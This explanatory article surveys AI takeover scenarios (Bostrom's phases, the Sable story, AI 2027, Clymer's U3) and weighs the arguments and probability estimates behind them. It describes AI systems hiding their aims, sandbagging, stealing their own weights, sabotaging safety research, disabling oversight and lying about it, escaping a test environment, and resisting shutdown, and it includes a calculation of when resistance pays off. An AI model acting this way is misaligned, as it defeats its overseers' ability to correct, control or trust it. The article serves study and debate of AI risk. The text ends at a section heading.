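# Scenarios of a superintelligent AI taking over computer systems undetected, and whether their probability figures have support

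## The scenario and the people who describe it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems hold power that people can no longer take back. In one common version, a company builds an AI that is far better than any person at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Its aims differ from those its makers intended, but it behaves well whenever they check. It copies itself to machines outside the company, gets into the computers that run banks, power grids and telephone networks, and goes unnoticed until nobody can switch it off. In some accounts people then live on without a say in their own future, while in others they die. Many people who take this scenario seriously also estimate the probability of such an outcome. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists estimates of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the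 AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

The usual objection is that such numbers are guesses. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physical theory and a record of smaller strikes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable, and they call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". Some people who supply the figures agree. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, put the chance at 10% to 20% in August 2026 and, as Scribner reports, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Someone could accept this objection to the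 numbers and still think that the events in the scenario might happen.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Programmers train most current models on examples instead of writing their behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The weights are stored in a file, which matters for the takeover scenario because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the maker's knowledge. Some makers give the file away, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download.

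A model that only answers questions does nothing between them. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task by taking many actions, such as browsing the web or running code, without a person approving each step. A small change turns a question-answering model into an agent. PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, an essay by a group that campaigns to halt the most powerful AI, gives the example of AutoGPT, a program that feeds a language model's output back to it as its next input.

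A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and hacking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn about such systems, sets a slightly higher bar in *The Problem* (2024), where the AI substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. Existing systems beat the best people at some tasks, but the scenario needs one that also wins at the tasks that matter when people with their own AI systems are trying to stop it.

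"Misaligned" describes an AI whose aims or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. It does not imply malice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had kept its skill but learned the wrong goal, and its behaviour during training would not have revealed this. In the takeover scenario, a system able to resist correction has the same kind of error. Verbs such as "hide" and "deceive" do not imply here that an AI has an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others, and make no assumption about whether an AI is conscious.

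Misalignment alone does not produce a takeover. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, separate alignment from control: a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. A takeover of the kind described above therefore needs two failures, one in the training of the AI and one in the barriers that hold it. (A person could also order an AI to seize power, in which case the AI might be doing exactly what its user intended.)

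### Four outcomes that run together

People use "takeover", "loss of control" and "doom" for events of very different sizes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who said that loss of control covers a "very wide spectrum". Taken literally, the term includes both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that gathers resources across the globe. Four outcomes need separating because they leave people with very different ways to respond.

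An AI might copy itself beyond its maker's control. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports how this could happen, according to Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. The AI would find a way to run on a cloud provider's hardware, either as a paying customer or without the knowledge of whoever pays, and its maker could no longer shut it down. The evidence that AI can do this is thin and somewhat old. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers a set of weights that researchers had presented as its own, but they add that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required for a cloud account. Uuk and colleagues found two usable studies of self-replication, which pointed in opposite directions. Both reviews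 rest largely on systems from 2025 or earlier. Even after a successful escape, the copy would need electricity and expensive chips, and the owners of those chips could shut it off if they found it.

Controlling much of the world's computing infrastructure is a far larger matter, and a different one, because an AI can control a computer without running on it, through a small piece of malicious software that takes orders from elsewhere. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. By Ortutay's account, he had in mind damage that could run to billions of dollars and could grow with more powerful AI. Societies have recovered from severe losses of that order. In 2024 a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, and technicians then repaired the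 machines. They could do so because nothing was working against them, whereas in the takeover scenario the AI would be.

Loss of human control over society means that people can no longer steer events, even if they understand what is going on. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen through hacking, but they also describe a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their oversight becomes nominal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption could make people lose control without any AI gaining it, a possibility that the word "takeover" obscures. For example, if a society's payments and power supply had collapsed, no human or AI might be in charge of it.

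MIRI expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. PauseAI counts extinction among the most likely results of a takeover, arguing that an AI indifferent to people would compete with them for resources and might see them as a threat to its goal, but it states that a takeover need not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also allows for irreversible outcomes in which people survive, ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

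In the scenario at the top of this section, an AI escapes, then seizes the infrastructure, then subdues society and then kills everyone. Each outcome depends on the one before it, so it can't be more probable than that one, and every step that could fail makes the later outcomes less probable. Evidence for an early outcome is therefore weak evidence for a late one. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. The break-in Ortutay describes shows models getting through a barrier meant to contain them, but it falls short even of self-copying.

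### Two professions

AI safety researchers write most of these scenarios. They study how AI systems come to behave as they do and how to keep that behaviour in line with what people intend. One of them, Joshua Clymer of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote a story about how AI might take over in two years. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution built around the story, describes it as "fictional yet plausible". Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over how AI companies conduct their work. In a post quoted in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Coxon conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

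Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and called them "sci-fi". Marin Ivezic, who writes about security at PostQuantum.com, is more receptive to them. The summary of *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power* (Ivezic, 2026) treats whether an AI would seek power as a matter of alignment and whether it could take power as a matter of security.

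Some news reports call members of both professions "security researchers". Britain's AI Safety Institute added to the confusion in 2025 by renaming itself the AI Security Institute. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two terms. They call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, and secure if it withstands interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its code. When a headline says "security researchers" predict a takeover, readers will picture people who know how networks are breached, but the prediction may come from someone who has never defended a network.

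Safety researchers have studied AI behaviour that network defenders have had little reason to learn about. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would bring restrictions. A defender who assumes that software does what its owner wants unless an outsider has tampered with it will miss this kind of threat.

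Defenders know the details that the sentence "the AI hacks into the power grid" omits, such as which traces an attacker leaves, how often a stolen password stops working partway through an intrusion, and how much targets differ in their resistance. Ortutay notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences against a new kind of attack, while schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. This knowledge makes taking over every system look harder, but taking over some of them look easy.

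Observers interpret the Hugging Face break-in differently depending on their professional background. Guerrero-Saade saw negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, likewise blamed test environments with "extremely lax" security and said that the agents did what they were trained to do. A safety researcher can accept all of this and still worry, because the safety literature warns about agents that break into outside companies when training has rewarded them for getting results. The negligence explanation concerns the security around the agents, while the safety researcher's worry concerns their behaviour.

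The two professions don't divide neatly into believers and sceptics either. John Thickstun of Cornell University studies methods for controlling what AI models do, which is close to the safety field. He told Ortutay that an internet takeover is unlikely anytime soon because so few computers could host the most capable models. Ivezic, who comes from security, counts the July intrusions as the first rung of the ladder. A person's field is a reason to trust them on part of the scenario, but neither field trains people to judge the later parts, where governments, armies and the public respond.

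### Scenario, argument and forecast

A scenario is a story of how something could happen. For example, a burglar notices the dark windows of a house while the family is on holiday, climbs in at the back and leaves with the silver. This could happen, but the family can't judge from the story how worried to be.

An argument consists of reasons to expect the story, or something like it. For a burglary, the reasons might be that the back window does not lock, the garden hides it from the street, and a burglar who tried the window would get in. Anyone can check these claims one at a time, and if the window does lock, they know which part of the argument fails.

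A forecast attaches a probability to a defined event by a defined date. If 20 out of 1,000 similar houses in the district had burglaries last year, 2% is a sensible figure for this house next year. That figure covers every route into the house. If only 3 of the 20 burglars came through a back window during a holiday, the story above has a 0.3% chance. Its vivid details make it easier to believe but less probable than burglary in general. A lock on the back window would not bring the risk of burglary to zero, because burglars could still get in another way.

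Writing on AI takeover contains scenarios, arguments and forecasts, often on the same page. Clymer's story is a scenario. PauseAI offers an argument in five steps: a superintelligent agent is likely to exist soon, some instance of it will attempt a takeover, the attempt is likely to succeed, the result is permanent, and it is probably bad for most people. An Anthropic safety researcher gave a forecast, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Those remarks led to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and a public dispute in September 2026.

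Unsupported numbers enter when the argument is turned into a forecast. A reader who grants PauseAI that an attempt is certain, and who takes "likely" to mean 70% in both places where it matters, gets a 49% chance of takeover. At 90%, the same argument gives 81%. The difference comes entirely from the number the reader chose. It is also a mistake to treat a weak forecast as a refutation of the argument, because a lack of statistics doesn't make computer systems secure.

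Grades of evidence can also be mistaken for probabilities. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that an AI would need for this sort of takeover, including deception and self-replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade means that some evidence points towards the danger, but that the experiments behind it have serious weaknesses, chiefly that artificial tests may not predict behaviour in real use. They state that the grade is not a probability estimate, so it cannot be converted into a figure such as 5%.

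Two questions therefore need separate answers. Are the scenario's assumptions about secrecy, control of computers and power over people correct? And does anything support the probabilities people attach to the scenario?

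## How the standard takeover story runs and what it assumes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the sequence that most takeover stories follow. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that can help to improve itself, although people still do most of the work. The second begins when the program contributes more to its own improvement than they do. Each version designs a better one, its ability rises steeply, and it may gain skills it lacked at the start. In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI settles on a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the fourth, it acts openly and may start by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

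Bostrom names six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI has one of these "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of everyone else in the world, so beating the best human hacker would not be enough. But an AI can use one strong ability to gain others. For instance, an AI that is very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacks.

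The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the guide, doubts that intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control mice. Davis's reply leaves all four phases possible, but it means we can't simply assume that the more intelligent side would win.

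Bostrom calls the switch from preparation to open action the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in a test does not distinguish an AI with harmful aims from one with good aims, because both want their makers to release them and so have a reason to behave well. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, this argument implies that no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and that someone may already have built an AI that is waiting to make one. The blogger suspects that Bostrom would in practice give some weight to a long record of good behaviour, but finds no such qualification in the chapter.

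### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell these phases as a story. Three chapters of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follow an AI named Sable, the newest model of a fictional company, Galvanic. Sable remembers what it learns, and it performs better the more machines it runs on. It talks in English but mostly reasons in long strings of numbers. In its first big test, Sable thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and produces more than a trillion of these strings, according to extracts from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If each string counted as one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

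Galvanic gives Sable a set of hard math problems. The company has trained it not to try to escape and has checked its safeguards on earlier models. But during the sixteen hours, Sable's thoughts drift into a new idiom, and a safeguard that should raise the alarm fails to do so. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers the next day, so while solving some of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its later copies to have. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but it withholds the proof to avoid unwanted attention.

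In the next part of the story, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* outlines it, Galvanic releases a weaker model to the public, and the least closely watched copies find one another and begin to plot. Some steal the full model's weights from Galvanic. Others steal cryptocurrency and use it to rent computers, where they start a large copy of Sable that nobody monitors. This copy gathers money, hardware and human helpers, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. It quietly sabotages rival companies so that no competitor appears.

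At this point Sable could kill everyone, but it would not survive without people to maintain its data centres. It also puts off making itself much more intelligent, since it can't be sure that a successor would share its aims. It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives each infected person an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and they let AI do the work of the sick and the dead. With that computing power, Sable works out how to make a successor share its aims and becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs people, and they die, either because it kills them or because its factories make the planet uninhabitable.

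Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped to write a rival scenario described below, objects to how quickly Sable becomes dangerous. It takes one night, because Sable gets so much better when it runs on more machines. Alexander complains that the technique behind this jump is invented and is exactly what Yudkowsky and Soares need to justify their differences with more moderate researchers. AI in Context dropped the technique when it retold the story in a 40-minute video. Its Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, and the video's makers suggest that stronger versions of existing technology might be enough. This answers the complaint that the technique is invented, but without a sudden jump, the story needs another reason why nobody sees trouble coming in the weaker models.

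In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds the humans' behavior in the story less believable than the AI's. Galvanic does no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt Sable just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus also lists points where ordinary caution would have hindered Sable. Researchers could have worried about the new idiom, Galvanic could have guarded its weights better, and the laboratories that Sable used to make the virus could have guarded their equipment better.

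### Takeover by promotion

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover that involves much less breaking into computers. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about fifty times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, while its trainers could check its honesty only on a narrow range of questions. It comes to treat everything except progress in AI research as an annoying constraint, much as some chief executives treat regulations.

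Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Researchers then find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, which suggests that the undisturbed copies have been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking often about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. But the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

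Agent-5 then gains power by being useful. It becomes the favourite adviser of officials and generals, and by mid-2028 it has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers. It uses ordinary lobbying, and AI 2027 notes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. It strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart against the humans of both countries. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve everyone but which actually serves the two AIs. Consensus-1 waits until robots can run the economy and then, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. AI 2027 also includes an ending in which the committee votes to slow down and humans stay in control.

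Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* appeared in February 2025, two months before that one, and already had several of the same elements. In the story, an AI named U3 grows out of a loop in which models improve themselves, and it automates its maker's research. People worry that they can't follow its reasoning, but they set the worry aside because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 develops its own aims while appearing cooperative, and secretly gains control of its maker's systems.

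| Story | Who acts | How long it stays hidden | What it needs | When people notice | What it is for, according to its author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's phases | One AI that has improved itself | Throughout its preparation; no length given | At least one ability greater than the rest of the world's | When it acts openly | To show how a takeover might go |
| Sable | One model in many copies | Through a plague that lasts for years | Stolen weights, stolen money, rented computers, human helpers, laboratories | They notice the attacks and the plague but never suspect an AI | To give a concrete example; the details are not a prediction |
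| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 and its successors, later with a Chinese AI | Researchers suspect Agent-4 within weeks; the final betrayal stays hidden until 2030 | Its maker's computers, official trust, robot factories | September 2027, to no effect | "Predictive accuracy", through one of many possible futures |
| Clymer's story | U3 | Behind a cooperative front, in a story that spans about two years | Its maker's systems | Early worries, which competition overrides | To outline a plausible near-term takeover |

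The last column affects what counts as a fair criticism. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Vague claims are more likely to be true, but Lifland thinks it is useful to work through a specific course of events even if it is unlikely. A critic who shows that one event in the scenario is improbable is therefore making a point the team already accepts. When the team published the scenario, they thought 2027, the year in its title, was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

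### The argument in six premises

Without their names and dates, the stories share one argument:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its aims conflict with ours, and control would serve those aims.
3. It stays undetected for long enough.
4. It can control enough computers.
5. Controlling those computers gives it power over people.
6. Nobody, human or AI, can reverse this.

If all six premises are true, the result is a takeover. Extinction requires a further step, and Bostrom's is that people consist of useful atoms and depend on resources that an AI could put to other uses. PauseAI's five-step argument combines premises 3, 4 and 5 into a single claim that an attempt would probably succeed, which obscures the parts that a network engineer or a general might be able to assess.

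The stories satisfy the premises in different ways. Sable escapes before it is superintelligent, so premise 1 comes true only near the end, when it becomes superintelligent using computers its victims have given it. In *AI 2027*, the AI meets premise 4 without breaking into anything, because its maker and the government give it the machines.

Premise 3 varies the most. Sable stays undetected in the sense that nobody attributes the damage to an AI. In IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an AI with no fixed lifespan stays quiet for longer than any human plan lasts. In *AI 2027*, researchers correctly work out what Agent-4 is doing, but it survives because they can't prove it before the vote. Showing that people would notice a rogue AI within a month would therefore refute the Sable story but not *AI 2027*.

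Premise 6 must cover other AIs as well as people. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage before it has a rival. In the other stories, Sable sabotages its competitors and Agent-5 bargains with its only equal. As the bargain illustrates, a world with several powerful AIs is safer for people only if some of those AIs side with people.

### Whether its aims would conflict with ours

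Premise 2 has been argued for the longest. The classic defence is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An AI could be highly skilled in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

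Many people feel that a truly intelligent being would see that this was pointless or that hurting people is wrong. Bostrom replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning. If moral insight is a part of reason that a good planner can lack, then a superintelligence can lack it too.

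The thesis is only about what is possible. It means that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but it doesn't predict which goals a company's training will produce. Bostrom added in 2012 that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is probably easier to build into an AI than a concern for human welfare. His remark poorly fits the models that companies have since trained on enormous amounts of human writing, because nobody has an easy way to give them any exact goal, simple or complicated.

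The reason to expect conflict is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's first example is survival. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists tomorrow, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then no longer work toward the old one. Better thinking, better technology and more resources also help with a wide range of goals.

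Even a modest goal can have this effect. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 32 paperclips and tries to maximize its chance of success. Once it has made them, it can recount them, then build better instruments and count again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside and the AI has no other goal, it never has a reason to stop acquiring the means for another check.

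The argument depends heavily on that "if", and Bostrom adds other conditions. An agent whose technology makes extra resources hard to obtain may not find them worth the effort, and equally powerful rivals complicate the argument further. An agent might even change its own goals to win partners' trust.

Whether an AI does better by resisting shutdown depends partly on how likely people are to finish its task without it. Suppose the task has a 90% chance of being completed if the AI keeps running and a 20% chance if it accepts shutdown, because people may finish the job themselves. If the AI resists and fails, people scrap the project and the chance is zero. Resistance is then the better choice if it has more than about a 22% chance of working (0.2 divided by 0.9). If people would very likely finish the job without the AI, so that accepting shutdown leaves an 80% chance of completion, resistance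 needs more than about an 89% chance of working.

Premise 2 therefore depends on the premises that follow it. An AI has much less reason to seek control if it expects people to catch it, but if it is certain to win, even a tiny gain gives it a reason to try. Good security would both stop attempts and give an AI less reason to make them.

The calculation also assumes that an action serves a goal if it makes success more probable. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. Having money makes most projects more likely to succeed than having none, but it doesn't follow that getting rich is the best next step in most projects.

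A more common objection is that AI doesn't want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised it in January 2025, in a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. Gowers (2026) recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he argued an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us, and he doubted that it had any. By October 2026 he had come to regard such objections as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and have well-known rejoinders. He remains very uncertain about the size of the risk, and asks only that people who dismiss it find answers to the rejoinders.

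Yudkowsky and Soares reply by defining wanting in terms of behaviour. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins, so they are willing to say that it "wants" to win. In their view, training that rewards success will produce wants of this kind whether or not the system feels anything. Bostrom makes a similar point about people. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because the trouble from not doing it would interfere with everything else they care about.

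This answers the objection that machines have no feelings, but it does not fully establish premise 2. Stockfish protects its queen but does nothing to stop its user from closing the window, because it can predict or influence only events on the board. A takeover requires an AI that has long-term aims in the wider world and takes its own possible shutdown into account when planning. An agent that works for days on a company's computers is closer to this than a chess program is, but doing long tasks does not by itself mean that it has long-term aims of its own.

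In *AI 2027*, no single copy of Agent-4 cares whether OpenBrain switches it off, since that happens constantly in ordinary work. But the collective of copies tries to preserve itself and extend its influence, for the same reasons that human organisations do. If real systems developed this way, an experimenter could watch many individual copies accept shutdown and learn little about how the group would respond.

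Other critics grant that AI will have aims but expect training to make those aims tolerable. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that it won't. Natural selection favoured traits that spread human genes, yet it produced people who love ice cream and invented contraception. They think training for helpfulness will misfire in a similar way. They imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and has no use for people. In a still more complicated one, it prefers strings of nonsense that happen to register with it as good conversation.

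In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They argue that evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what a brain learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

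One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that engineers have less control than this suggests. Training can change every weight, but a fairly simple scoring rule and an automatic procedure determine the changes. The coin-collecting agent in Bengio and colleagues' report supports this reply, because it learned the wrong goal even though training acted directly on its network. However, the agent was a toy example, and its trainers could have corrected it by moving the coin around during training. It is unclear whether developers of far more capable systems will anticipate every situation they need to vary in training to prevent similar errors.

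Both sides also cite the behaviour of real models. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident, including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that let a person die in a constructed test to save themselves, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human, and that such incidents are rare among the millions of daily conversations people have with AI.

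Barnett and colleagues are right that the list is poor evidence of anything alien, but premise 2 doesn't require alien aims. As another reader observed in the forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly object to AIs that are morally similar to humans, since the two favour making humans more intelligent. That argument doesn't work against someone who would be afraid of both the more intelligent humans and the AIs.

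Bostrom's theses establish that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and that an agent with far-reaching aims and good prospects of success would have a use for control. Whether the training companies actually use produces such aims remains an open empirical question. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that their own answers are guesses, and they find no consensus on what goals early human-level systems will have. Premise 2 is a real possibility with some laboratory evidence behind it, but those who treat it as nearly certain rely too heavily on the evolutionary analogy.

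### The proof that Sable held back

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis marked the AI Sable as far beyond the machines that existed when they wrote it. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so readers can no longer dismiss that part of the story as fantasy.

The proof also shows that a model can have this ability without the rest of the plot happening. Sable combines mathematical talent with hostile aims, hacking skill and good judgement about what its makers will notice, and a proof is evidence only of the mathematical talent. Unlike Sable, the AI that settled the question gave its users the result they wanted.

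One open success doesn't show how many earlier failures were genuine, because a model that found a proof and concealed it would have looked the same as one that couldn't find it. It does show a limit to what concealment can achieve when several companies are developing AI, since Sable's silence would have kept the theorem unproved only until another company's model proved it. That is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares have Sable sabotage the competition.

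The date also affects how people would respond. Kraus complained in December 2025 that the world around Sable doesn't change while AI advances. By the time AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, people had already traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models. Investigators who have seen one such case are more likely to consider an AI when they meet the next strange intrusion, so the book's assumption that nobody would think of it holds up less well than its assumption about mathematics.

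### The charge that nothing could refute the story

A failed proof could come from an AI that is hiding its ability or from one that lacks it. This ambiguity is an example of what bothers Barnett and colleagues about the whole genre. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They say that a theory that covers only future superintelligence is unfalsifiable in practice. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict that models with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly, then declared that their theory had always been compatible with this. Barnett and colleagues compare the method to theology.

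Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Barnett and colleagues, argue that when a chatbot says it is friendly and here to serve, this is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because the company kept training it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

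The comparison is not quite fair. People trust the colleague partly because they know what humans are like and partly because nobody spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to produce friendly behaviour. But an AI's friendly behaviour is still weak evidence that it is safe. If years of such behaviour in new situations should not lower anyone's estimate of the danger at all, then unfriendly behaviour should not raise it much either, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat their six incidents as confirmation while dismissing the friendly behaviour as noise.

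Defenders of these stories also question the demand for observable evidence. A reader in the forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them before they can observe them. The charge of unfalsifiability can also be made against the opposite view, because someone who expects powerful, goal-directed AI to stay harmless predicts much the same events as Yudkowsky and Soares until the very end, and has no more evidence until then.

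*AI 2027* largely escapes the charge of unfalsifiability because it attaches dates to its claims so that people can later judge who was right. In its scenario, an AI matches the best human programmers at lower cost by March 2027, and one vastly surpasses the best human AI researchers by that November. Both dates can be checked soon. Missing them would count against the timetable without affecting premises 2 to 6, while meeting them would support premise 1 and little else. The charge is best assessed one premise at a time, since experimenters can already test parts of some premises, such as how well a model conceals a forbidden task, but can test almost nothing in premise 6 yet.

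The two sides disagree most deeply about whether failed takeover attempts will come before an AI is able to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares believe in a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. In their view, engineers can test their methods only before the gap, and the methods have to work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues expect AI's power to grow gradually instead. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to have similarly middling power for a long time, during which people can find and fix faults.

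If AIs progress gradually, some should attempt a takeover and fail before any succeeds, so a long absence of failed attempts among increasingly powerful systems would be good evidence against premise 2. If there is a sudden jump instead, there might be no failures to observe. Kraus finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a jump. The burden is on them to explain it, because without the jump their theory makes a testable prediction. However, the test works only if people can recognise a failed attempt.

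## What it would take to stay undetected

To recognise a failed takeover attempt, people would have to notice what an AI had done, trace it to the AI and understand what it meant. They could go wrong at any of these steps, so a story in which the AI stays "undetected" may be making any of four claims:

1. Nobody sees the AI's aims.
2. Nobody sees its actions.
3. People see its actions but blame someone else.
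4. People see its actions but don't understand them, or don't act on them in time.

Agent-5 in *AI 2027* advises officials and lobbies governments openly, so a network defender has no secret act to catch. The plot works because people are wrong about what Agent-5 wants. Sable also has to break into computers. Each time, people miss the break-in, blame the wrong party, or fail to respond. Nobody sees Sable steal its own weights, but intelligence agencies see its later attacks and blame human hackers.

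An AI would need to hide its aims only until its makers could no longer retrain it or switch it off, and its actions only until it held enough computers to survive a concerted effort to remove it. If it could get there in an afternoon, it would need hardly any secrecy, but if it needed two years, it would have to stay hidden through many changes of staff, software and security tools. Judging whether an AI could stay hidden therefore requires specifying how much it must do before discovery stops mattering.

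### The arithmetic of secrecy

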